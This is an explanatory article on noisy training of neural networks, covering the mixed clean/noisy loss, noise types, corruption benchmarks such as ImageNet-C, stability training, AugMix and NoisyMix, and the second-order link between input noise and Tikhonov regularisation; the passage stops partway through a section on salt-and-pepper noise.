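# Noisy training of neural networks: mixing clean and noise-corrupted examples in the loss

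## What noisy training is and where it came from

Noisy training is a way of fitting a neural network so that it keeps working when random noise disturbs its inputs. Engineers add random noise to copies of the training examples, keep the labels unchanged, and train the network on the clean and noisy versions together. The loss gives the clean versions a weight of λ, called the mixing weight, and the noisy versions a weight of 1 − λ. The method has been used on photographs, recorded speech, and data that a phone scrambles before sending it to a server. Noise is easy to generate, but it is harder to choose the right amount and kind, and to keep the network accurate on clean inputs.

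### Training a classifier

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is arranged in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a probability for each class and chooses the class with the highest. The training set pairs every input with a label, the correct class. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for image classification, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as plane, cat and truck.

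Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which Yin, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Noisy training for deep neural networks in speech recognition*, write as

E(θ) = − Σₙ Σₖ yₖ⁽ⁿ⁾ ln fₖ(x⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here θ stands for all the weights, x⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th training input, fₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The zeros remove all but one term per example, so the loss on a single example is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

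The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small constant, the learning rate. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every step would be slow, so in practice each step uses a batch, a small random group of examples. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128 with a learning rate of 0.01, making 100 passes over the data at about 352 steps per pass. Noisy training keeps this procedure but changes which inputs go into the batch and how much each one's loss counts.

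### How clean-trained networks fail

Patel, Kaphle and colleagues (2026), in *ODF-Net*, trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on clean CIFAR-10 images only. It classified 86.3% of clean test images correctly. On the same images with Gaussian noise, its accuracy fell to 62.4%, averaged over five noise strengths, and with impulse noise it fell to 61.9%. Changing the brightness had little effect (84.2%). Higher accuracy on clean images does not prevent such drops. The ResNet-18 of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues reached about 93% on clean images but only about 25% when noise turned a fifth of the pixels black or white, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

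Images with light noise still seem to contain the information needed to recognize them. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), a small amount of noise cut the accuracy of VGG-16, an image network of the time, from 89.9% to 44.0%, while people's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. Under heavy noise, two other networks in that comparison, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, labeled almost every image "bottle".

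Networks that mark regions of an image show a similar collapse. *Defect Detection in Magnetic Systems Using U-Net and Statistical Measures* (2026) tested networks that label each pixel as defect or background, and scored them by the Dice coefficient, an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. With Gaussian noise of variance 10⁻⁴ (a standard deviation of 0.01) on one of the input types, networks trained on clean data scored about 0.05, often because they labelled most of the image as defect. Networks trained on matching noise scored about 0.85. At variances of 10⁻² and above, however, most of the noise-trained networks also fell below 0.1.

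### Kinds of noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each input value. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero, whose standard deviation σ is the noise level. About 68% of them lie within σ of zero, and about 95% within 2σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.1 produces visible grain and a σ of 0.5 hides most detail. Sums outside this range are usually clipped to 0 or 1, so strong noise also produces many pure black and white values.

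Laplace noise is also additive, but its density, exp(−|z|/b)/(2b), has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it changes most values very little and a few by a large amount. Its standard deviation is b√2. At equal standard deviation, a Laplace draw is more than three standard deviations from zero about 1.4% of the time, roughly five times as often as a Gaussian draw.

Salt-and-pepper noise, a form of impulse noise, sets each pixel with some probability to the smallest possible value (pepper) or the largest (salt), and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of the pixels for their mild, moderate and strong settings, half with salt and half with pepper. This erases some values and leaves the rest exact, whereas additive noise blurs every value but erases none completely, except through clipping. A network could cope with salt-and-pepper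 noise by ignoring outliers, but that does little against additive noise.

### Measuring robustness

All of these failures are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network is trained on and those it receives in use. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, varied the training noise and test noise independently, using small networks and images of handwritten digits. For each level of test noise, the best level of training noise was about the same. Clean training data were best only for clean test data. Noisy training can be seen as moving the training inputs closer to those expected in use, which requires some idea of what those will be.

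Clean accuracy and noise robustness therefore have to be measured together. Clean accuracy is the share of uncorrupted test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Noise robustness is how well it does on test inputs with random noise added, averaged over random draws of the noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes such average-case performance from the worst case, where an adversary tailors a small change to the particular network.

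Hendrycks and Dietterich also built the test sets that most later image work uses. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to its validation images, each at five severities:

- noise: Gaussian, shot (the graininess of light itself at low intensity) and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather and light: snow, frost, fog and brightness
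- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for the two CIFAR collections, which have ten and a hundred classes.

The usual summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption c, take the network's error rates at the five severities, add them up, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

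E is the network's error and A is AlexNet's. The mCE is the average of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hard corruptions from dominating the average and gives AlexNet a score of 100. The unscaled version averages the error rates without dividing them.

The scaled and unscaled errors differ considerably for practically the same network. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C, an unscaled error of 60.8%, for a clean-trained ResNet-50 with 76.1% clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich list a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy at a scaled mCE of 76.7. AlexNet's average error in Rusak and colleagues' tests is 78.9%, and 60.8 is about 77% of that, so the scaling accounts for the difference.

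Papers do not always make clear whether their mCE is scaled by a reference model's error, so comparing values across papers requires checking the denominator first. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) prints both the scaled and unscaled formulas. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) scales by AlexNet's error on ImageNet-C but does not scale on the CIFAR sets, and it reports average errors between 26.9% and 30.8% for four clean-trained networks on CIFAR-10-C. Patel and colleagues use the name mCE for the unscaled error, which is 29.8% for their ResNet-18, and warn against comparing it with scaled values. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, replaces AlexNet with other reference models and averages over 49 corruptions.

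A network can also have a low mCE even though its accuracy falls steeply on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error to measure only the loss due to corruption. By that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet; its better mCE came from being more accurate in general. The model in *DINOv3* (2025), with a simple classifier on top, reached 88.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet and 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. That is far below either of ResNet-50's scores. The ResNet results describe fairly small networks with modest training data and don't represent the state of image recognition today.

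Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the corruptions in these test sets to be new to the network and discouraged training on them, but Gaussian noise is one of the 15, so a network trained with it has already seen a test corruption. Rusak and colleagues therefore also report a score that leaves out the three noise corruptions. Their clean-trained ResNet-50 gets 42.3% on the remaining twelve, which implies only about 27% on the three noises. A clean-trained network thus has the most room to improve on noise, but improvement there is the weakest evidence of how it handles corruptions in general.

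### Other uses of noise in training

Noisy training corrupts only the inputs and keeps the labels correct, a setting that Tahmassebpur and colleagues call attribute noise. The term "noisy data" often refers instead to data with wrong labels, and a network that fits such data learns false answers. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), for instance, deliberately corrupts the labels of CIFAR training images but adds no noise to the images.

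Noise can also be added to the weights, as Jim, Horne and Giles did with networks that process sequences in *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks*. The mathematical analysis in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* shows that input noise favours networks whose output changes smoothly with the input, while weight noise favours those whose output changes smoothly with the weights. Weak noise on the target outputs only adds a constant to the loss, so it cannot improve generalisation.

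Denoising autoencoders are closer to noisy training because they also receive corrupted inputs, but they learn to restore the clean input. Noisy training keeps the class label as the target, so the network can discard anything in the input that does not help predict the label. Yin and colleagues make this distinction for speech, and also distinguish noisy training from multi-condition training, which uses recordings made in noisy places. They create noisy examples by mixing clean speech with separately recorded noise, so one clean recording can be used many times.

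### From jitter to privacy

The first users of input noise mostly wanted better generalisation, meaning correct answers on new, ordinary inputs. Sietsma and Dow reported in 1991 that adding noise to the training inputs helped with this, and *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* cites them among its forerunners. Also in 1991, Koistinen and Holmström made artificial training examples by adding noise to the originals in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*. They linked the practice to kernel density estimation, a statistical method that places a small bump of probability around every data point.

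By the end of the decade, the observation had reached textbooks. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) cites a string of studies in which small amounts of input noise, or "jitter", improved generalisation and fault tolerance. Reed and Marks explain that with fresh noise at every presentation, the network never receives exactly the same input twice and has a harder time memorising the data. They illustrate this with a deliberately oversized network of 671 weights and only 31 training points. Trained without noise, the network learned a contorted boundary between the two classes. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the inputs, the boundary was much smoother, even after very long training.

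Matsuoka had meanwhile looked for a formal explanation in *Noise injection into inputs in back-propagation learning* (1992), and Grandvalet and Canu followed up in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"* (1995). Bishop showed the equivalence stated in the title of his 1995 paper, *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization*. Regularisation here means adding a term to the loss that favours smooth solutions.

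The name "noisy training" comes from speech recognition, where Yin and colleagues used it in work published in 2014 and 2015. They built on the older theory, but they aimed to recognise speech in places such as cars and cafeterias, where the noise is much stronger and more varied than the theory assumed. The Arden system in *Not Just Privacy* (2018) runs the first layers of a network on a phone and deliberately adds noise to their output to protect the user's privacy. It uses noisy training to make the server's part of the network tolerate this noise.

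## The mixed loss, step by step

In slightly simplified notation, the Arden system described in *Not Just Privacy* uses this mixed loss for each example:

J_mix = λ J(x) + (1 − λ) J(x + z)

where J(x) is the loss on the clean input x, z is random noise, and both terms use the same label. Arden applies the formula to the numbers that a phone sends to a server, with Laplace noise and an extra loss term, but it works equally well for pixels and Gaussian noise. At λ = 1 it is ordinary training, and at λ = 0 the network trains on noisy copies only.

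Papers differ in which loss term is multiplied by λ. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) applies λ to the loss on the altered copy (an image with shifted contrast), so a larger λ in that paper puts more emphasis on altered images.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.82 on a clean image and 0.25 on its noisy copy. The losses are then 0.2 and 1.4. With λ = 0.5 the mixed loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.8, and with λ = 0.2 it is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.16. The network is the same in both cases, so mixed losses can be used to compare networks only if they were computed with the same λ.

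When the clean and noisy versions have equal weights, the noisy one has more influence on training. A classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities. As the correct class's score rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. This rate is 0.18 for the clean image and 0.75 for the noisy one. After weighting, the noisy image's rate is about four times the clean image's at λ = 0.5 and about 17 times at λ = 0.2. The weighted rates are equal when λ is about 0.8. The imbalance shrinks as the network gets better at classifying noisy inputs.

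### One training step

The paired form of noisy training runs every example through the network twice:

```
for each batch of N examples (x, y):
    z       = fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ
    x_noisy = clip(x + z, 0, 1)
    L_clean = average loss of the network on (x, y)
    L_noisy = average loss of the network on (x_noisy, y)
    L       = λ * L_clean + (1 - λ) * L_noisy
    g       = gradient of L with respect to the weights
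    weights = weights - learning_rate * g
```

The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so a single update trains the network on both the clean and noisy versions. Drawing fresh noise z each time makes memorisation harder. The loss on each draw is also a rough estimate of the average loss over all possible noise, and training lowers this average in the long run.

### Paired and split batches

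The split form uses only one version of each example per step. A fraction λ of the batch stays clean, the rest gets noise, and every image counts equally in the loss. Rusak and colleagues trained this way, adding noise to half of each batch to preserve clean accuracy. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and used a noise level of 0.5. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, which includes Gaussian noise, rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%.

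Both forms follow the same gradient on average. For one example and one weight of the network, let g be the gradient from the clean version and g′ the gradient from the noisy version. The split form uses g with probability λ and g′ with probability 1 − λ, so its expected value is λE[g] + (1 − λ)E[g′]. The paired form always uses λg + (1 − λ)g′, which has the same expected value. The equality is only approximate for networks with batch normalisation, which rescales inner values using averages over the batch, so the output for a clean image depends on how many noisy images share its batch.

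The forms differ in cost and in variance, meaning how much the gradient scatters around its average from step to step. For a single example, the split form's variance is larger by

λ(1 − λ) E[(g − g′)²]

because of the extra randomness in which version the example gets. The paired form removes this randomness but needs two passes through the network per example. The same computation would let a split batch hold twice as many different examples.

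Which is the better use of computation depends on how similar g and g′ are. *Augment your batch* (2019) points out that altered copies of one sample usually differ little and produce correlated gradients, so averaging over them reduces variance less than averaging over separate samples. As an illustration, take λ = 0.5, assume that g and g′ have the same mean and variance, and let their correlation be 0.8:

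| Batch | Different examples | Images processed | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 128 | 128 | 1.0 |
| Paired | 128 | 256 | 0.9 |
| Split, doubled | 256 | 256 | 0.5 |

Under these assumptions, a second version of every image reduces the variance by a tenth, whereas the same number of new images halves it.

The paired form also uses half its computation on clean images, even when λ gives them little weight. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, analysed a similar choice for datasets that contain two groups in the wrong proportions. Training can weight the groups differently, as in the paired form, or draw examples in the right proportions, as in the split form. Both methods have the same expected gradient, but its variance can be much larger with weighting. In a one-parameter example, the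 groups made up 40% and 60% of the population but 90% and 10% of the data. Weighted training soon jumped from near the best solution to a worse one, while resampled training stayed near the best.

Noisy training is unlikely to fail that badly, because its weights are less extreme. In An and colleagues' example, each member of the rare group counted six times as much as in an unweighted average. In a paired batch, the corresponding factor is 2(1 − λ) for a noisy copy and 2λ for a clean image, so it never exceeds 2.

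However, lower variance does not always produce a better network. In *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) put several randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image into a batch. In one CIFAR-100 experiment with batches of 1,024 images and 400,000 updates, test accuracy rose from 72.1% with 1,024 different images per batch to 73.7% with four copies each of 256 images, even though the gradient varied more and the training loss fell more slowly with the copies.

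Fort and colleagues argue that randomness in which images enter the batch helps the network generalise, while randomness in how each image is altered hurts. Using several copies of each image increases the first kind of randomness and reduces the second. In small batches, though, the gain usually took more updates. These results are a reason to try paired batches despite the variance argument, especially when batches are large. They do not show that pairing improves noise robustness, because Fort and colleagues did not train with noise and measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

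### λ as a guess about deployment

A split batch is a small sample from a hypothetical population in which a fraction λ of inputs is clean and the rest have the training noise added. The mixed loss, λE[J(x)] + (1 − λ)E[J(x + z)], is the average loss over that population. Noisy training is therefore ordinary training on this population, and choosing λ amounts to guessing what fraction of inputs will be clean when the network is used.

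The guessed share of clean inputs can determine which of two networks has the lower average loss. Network A has the losses from the earlier example, 0.2 on clean inputs and 1.4 on noisy ones, and network B has 0.3 and 0.7. If half the inputs in use are clean, A's average loss is 0.8 and B's is 0.5, but if 95% are clean, A's is 0.26 and B's is 0.32. The averages are equal when 87.5% of inputs are clean.

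The right value of λ also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 90% of inputs are clean but a mistake on a noisy input does five times as much harm, the clean and noisy losses should be weighted in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, which makes λ about 0.64 instead of 0.9. The kind and strength of the noise also have to be guessed.

With an ideal network, λ would often not matter. Strong pixel noise is easy to detect, so a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data could learn separate responses to clean and noisy images, and the best response to each would be the same for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. λ matters when a noisy input could also be a clean input of another class, or when the network has too little capacity, data or training time to handle both clean and noisy inputs well. Real networks do run into such limits. In the Arden tests, networks trained with a λ of 0.2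 or 0.5 had unexpectedly low accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### Stability training

A consistency loss handles the noisy copy differently. It does not compare the network's output for the copy with the label, but penalises differences between that output and the output for the clean input. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, proposed the loss

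L = J(x) + α D(f(x), f(x + z))

where f(x) is the network's output, D measures the distance between two outputs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The label appears only in the first term.

Zheng and colleagues left the label out of the second term because ordinary training on noisy images had made their network underfit, meaning it no longer learned the original task well. The task was to rank images by similarity, and the score was the number of correct orderings minus the number of incorrect ones. The score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at a noise level of 0.1 and 5,065 at 0.2.

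For classifiers they used the distance

D = − Σₖ fₖ(x) ln fₖ(x + z)

This formula is a cross-entropy, although they call it the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy (uncertainty) of the clean prediction, so it also favours confident predictions on clean inputs. The KL divergence is Σₖ fₖ(x) ln[fₖ(x)/fₖ(x + z)], which is zero when the two outputs match. In the earlier two-class example, the KL divergence is 0.72 and the cross-entropy is 1.20.

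The KL divergence does not depend on the label, so it is zero when the network makes the same mistake, with the same output, on both versions. It is also zero when the network gives the same output for every input, so only the label loss on clean inputs trains the network to predict the correct labels. When the network is confident and correct on the clean image, however, the KL divergence is almost equal to the label loss on the noisy copy. Stability training is then nearly equivalent to using the mixed loss with λ = 1/(1 + α), apart from a constant factor.

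Zheng and colleagues searched α between 0.001 and 1, roughly equivalent to λ between 0.999 and 0.5. The method's effect may therefore be mild partly because the noisy copies have a small weight, rather than because their label is missing.

Running two versions of each image doubles the batch. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues first trained the network normally and then applied the stability loss only while fine-tuning its last layers. They report that this worked as well as using the loss throughout. They trained with Gaussian noise but tested on JPEG compression, using the Inception image network on ImageNet:

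| Test images | Normal training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

The gain under heavy compression is substantial, and clean accuracy did not drop. The table has no row for a classifier trained on noisy images with labels, so it does not show whether the consistency loss was necessary.

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with training on labelled noisy images. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images from 200 ImageNet classes for 30 passes over the data, then continued for 10 passes with one of the two methods. When training on labelled noisy images, they added noise to each image with a probability of 0.5 or 1.

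When every training image was noisy, labelled training with its best settings beat stability training at a test noise level of 0.05, which Laermann and colleagues considered realistic, but did worse at other levels. Poor settings also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Keeping half the images clean made this drop smaller but also lowered peak performance somewhat. The performance of stability training depended much less on its settings, which is useful when the noise in use is unknown.

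The comparison has two weaknesses. First, stability training processed twice as many images as the labelled method in 10 passes. Laermann and colleagues also tried 20 passes for the labelled method, which barely improved its best result, though this used each label twice as often. Second, at least half of the labelled method's images were always noisy, while the weakest stability penalty, α = 0.01, corresponds to a λ of about 0.99. A labelled loss with a similarly small weight on the noisy copies might have been just as forgiving.

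### AugMix and NoisyMix

AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, compares three versions of each image, one clean and two altered:

L = J(x) + α JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M)], with M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)/3

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the three versions, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence from their mean. The KL divergence between two predictions can grow without limit, but JS for three predictions cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.1, which limits how much one badly distorted copy can add to the loss. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which applies the same loss to vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, gives AugMix's α as 12. JS values tend to be small, so this weight has less effect than its size suggests. With two classes, if the correct one gets a probability of 0.82 on the clean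 image and 0.25 on both copies, JS is about 0.15 and the weighted penalty about 1.8.

AugMix uses no noise or blur in training, since both appear in the test sets. It makes its copies by applying random chains of operations such as rotation and posterisation (reducing the number of colour levels), then blending the results with the original image. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%.

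Most of the benefit came from the blended images rather than the consistency loss. On CIFAR-10-C, standard training gave an average error of 26.9%. Training on the blended images with labels alone reduced it to 13.1%, and the full AugMix loss reduced it to 11.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, the errors were 53.3%, 39.8% and 35.9%.

Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, brought noise back in. Their loss is

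L = L_NFM + γ L_JS

The first term, noisy feature mixup, blends two examples x₁ and x₂ in a random proportion m, blends their labels in the same proportion, and computes the label loss on

(1 + σ₁ξ₁)(m x₁ + (1 − m) x₂) + σ₂ξ₂

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are random noise and σ₁ and σ₂ set its strength. The first kind of noise scales with the input values and the second is simply added. The blending and the noise can also take place at an inner layer. The second term, weighted by γ, is a Jensen–Shannon penalty that compares the prediction for a blend of the original images with predictions for blends of their AugMix versions. Unlike stability training, NoisyMix thus computes its label loss on noisy inputs.

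A ResNet-50 trained with NoisyMix reached 52.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.3% for one trained with AugMix, and the two were almost equal on clean images (77.6% and 77.5%). Without the three noise corruptions, which resemble the noise used in NoisyMix training, the lead shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.9.

Erichson and colleagues also trained versions with some of the parts removed. All of the following networks used AugMix's altered images and were trained on CIFAR-100:

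| Added to the altered images | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| Consistency loss, noise | 80.9% | 66.7% |
| Consistency loss, blending | 82.1% | 69.3% |
| Blending, noise | 80.4% | 68.6% |
| Consistency loss, blending, noise | 81.3% | 71.9% |

Adding noise to the consistency loss alone barely changed robustness. When the network also trained on blended examples, noise raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.6 points and lowered it on clean images by 0.8 points. Adding the consistency loss to training that already used blending and noise raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.3 points and also improved it on clean images.

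## What small noise does to the loss

When the noise is weak, the loss averaged over the noise is approximately the clean loss plus a term for how sharply the loss curves around each training input. This formula shows how λ and σ combine and why noisy training tends to produce smoother networks, but it becomes inaccurate at noise levels that many experiments use.

### The second-order expansion

Suppose the input is a single number x and the noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability. The average noisy loss is then ½J(x + σ) + ½J(x − σ). If the loss is a straight line near x, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, and the average equals J(x). If the loss curves upwards, the rise is larger than the fall, and the average exceeds J(x) by about σ²J″(x)/2, where J″ is the second derivative.

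For an input with many values x₁, x₂, …, the Taylor expansion is

J(x + z) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ zᵢ ∂J/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ ∂²J/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

These derivatives are with respect to the input, not the weights. The next step is to average over the noise. Each zᵢ has mean zero, so the first-derivative terms vanish. Noise on different input values is independent, so zᵢzⱼ averages to zero unless i = j, and zᵢ² averages to σ². The result is

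E[J(x + z)] ≈ J(x) + (σ²/2) tr H

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and tr H, its trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries ∂²J/∂xᵢ². Only the mean and variance of the noise matter here, so weak Gaussian and weak Laplace noise with the same standard deviation have the same effect.

In the mixed loss, only the noisy part contributes the extra term:

J_mix ≈ J(x) + (1 − λ)(σ²/2) tr H

For weak noise, λ and σ therefore affect the loss only through the product (1 − λ)σ². For example, the product is about 0.005 when λ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, when λ = 0.9 and σ ≈ 0.22, and when λ = 0 and σ ≈ 0.07.

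### Squared error and Tikhonov regularisation

For a network with one output y(x) and a target t, the squared error is (y − t)². Its extra term splits into a slope part and a curvature part:

(σ²/2) tr H = σ² Σᵢ [(∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t) ∂²y/∂xᵢ²]

The slope part, (∂y/∂xᵢ)², is never negative and is large where the output changes quickly with the input. The curvature part, (y − t) ∂²y/∂xᵢ², can have either sign.

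In *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization*, Bishop argues that the curvature part is negligible at the optimum. Let m(x) be the average target for input x. Averaging over targets turns the factor y − t into y − m(x). Without noise, the best possible output is m(x) itself. Weak noise shifts the best output by an amount of order σ², so the whole curvature part, which has its own factor of σ², is only of order σ⁴. That leaves

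E[(y − t)²] + σ² E[Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²]

This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the squared derivatives of a function. In the mixed loss, the penalty's coefficient is (1 − λ)σ².

The argument requires weak, zero-mean noise that is uncorrelated between input values. It also requires plentiful data and a network flexible enough to come close to m(x). Individual errors y − t may be large, as long as they average out at each input. The claim applies only to the best network. Earlier in training, or in a network too small for the task, the curvature part may be substantial.

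Bishop proposed minimising the penalised error directly instead of adding noise. The full second-order formula is unsuitable for this because its curvature term can be arbitrarily negative. This problem comes entirely from truncating the expansion, since the true noisy error is an average of squares and can't fall below zero.

Reed and Marks also point out that noisy training reduces the slope at the training points, whereas ordinary regularisation usually aims for smoothness at all inputs. With weak noise, the network's output could still change steeply between training examples.

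### What the curvature part can do

Guozhong An's 1996 paper, *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, concludes that the penalties from input noise are related to but distinct from those of regularisation. According to the summary by Hua, Lowey and colleagues (2006) in *Noise-injected neural networks show promise for use on small-sample expression data*, An's objection to Bishop is that the curvature part of the penalty can be positive or negative, and one can ignore it only if the network fits well or is very smooth.

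The curvature part can make noise lower the loss. Suppose the output is y = x² and a training example has x = 0 and t = 1. The clean error is 1. Noise of either sign raises the output towards the target, and the average noisy error is 1 − 2σ² + 3σ⁴, or about 0.69 at σ = 0.5. The slope at x = 0 is zero, so a penalty on the slope alone would leave the loss unchanged.

The curvature part can also affect which network is best, even if its value at the optimum is close to zero. Suppose the true relation is t = x², the inputs are spread evenly over a long range, and the network trains on noisy copies only. Away from the ends of the range, the best output for a noisy input x is the average target of the clean inputs that could have produced it, which is x² + σ². Minimising the squared error with Bishop's slope penalty instead gives x² + 2σ², which shifts the curve up by twice as much.

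Training depends on how a term in the loss changes as the network changes, and the curvature part can change at a rate of order σ² even where its value is almost zero. So the equivalence in Bishop's title is not exact for curved functions, even to order σ². Noise does favour smaller slopes, as the equivalence implies, and the discrepancy disappears for straight lines.

Noise can also help when training data is scarce, even though Bishop's analysis assumes a large dataset. Hua and colleagues simulated classification problems with 10 to 100 training examples. Networks trained with added noise often beat the other classifiers in the study, and almost never did much worse than the best of them.

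### A worked example: fitting a line

Linear regression allows an exact calculation. Let the true relation be y = 2x with E[x²] = 1, and let the model be ŷ = wx, with a single weight w. The clean error is (2 − w)². Noise of variance σ² adds w²σ², so the mixed loss is

(2 − w)² + (1 − λ)σ²w²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best slope:

w = 2 / [1 + (1 − λ)σ²]

The model is linear in x, so it has no curvature part, and the second-order formula is exact at every noise level. The penalty on w² is the same as in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the weights of a linear model. With σ² = 0.25, the results are:

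| λ | Slope w | Clean error | Noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 0.049 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

At λ = 0 the slope shrinks by a fifth because noise makes up a fifth of the input's total variance (0.25 out of 1.25). A steeper line would fit the signal better but would also amplify the noise.

Moving from λ = 1 to 0.5 lowers the noisy error by 0.16 and raises the clean error by 0.049. Going on to λ = 0 lowers the noisy error by only another 0.04 and raises the clean error by another 0.11. The first step raises the clean error less because the clean error is flat around its minimum. A small change δ in the slope raises the clean error by only δ², while the noisy error falls roughly in proportion to δ.

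### Cross-entropy

Yin and colleagues carried the expansion over to cross-entropy and obtained the same extra term, half the noise variance times the summed second derivatives of the loss. If p is the probability of the correct class, this term is

(σ²/2) Σᵢ [(∂p/∂xᵢ)²/p² − (∂²p/∂xᵢ²)/p]

for each example. (Their intermediate formula has the denominators p and p² the wrong way round, but their final result is unaffected.) The slope part is (∂p/∂xᵢ)²/p², so a given slope counts about eleven times as much at p = 0.25 as at p = 0.82.

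Yin and colleagues state that the total of these terms over the training set is positive at the best weights. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the total cannot be negative, because shifting every training input by the same small amount has the same effect as changing the first layer's biases, the constants it adds. At the optimum no small change in the biases lowers the clean loss, so no common shift can lower it either. The term may still be negative for individual examples, or before training reaches an optimum.

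For two classes and a score that is a linear function of the input, with coefficients w, the extra term is

(σ²/2) p(1 − p) ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so an uncertain prediction contributes about 25 times as much as a confident one. The classifier can reduce the penalty with smaller coefficients or with a boundary farther from the training examples. Bishop also derived a first-derivative penalty for cross-entropy, and for this simple classifier it gives the same formula.

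### Noise that shifts the mean

Salt-and-pepper noise does not have mean zero. A white pixel can only become darker and a black pixel only lighter, so on average the noise reduces an image's contrast. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) derives the consequences for the loss in a study of training that alternates clean and noisy phases.

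Let q be the probability that noise replaces a pixel, with black (0) and white (1) equally likely. The average change in a pixel of value xᵢ is q(½ − xᵢ), and the average squared change is q(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²). The expansion becomes

E[J(x + z)] ≈ J(x) + q Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ) ∂J/∂xᵢ + (q/2) Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²) ∂²J/∂xᵢ²

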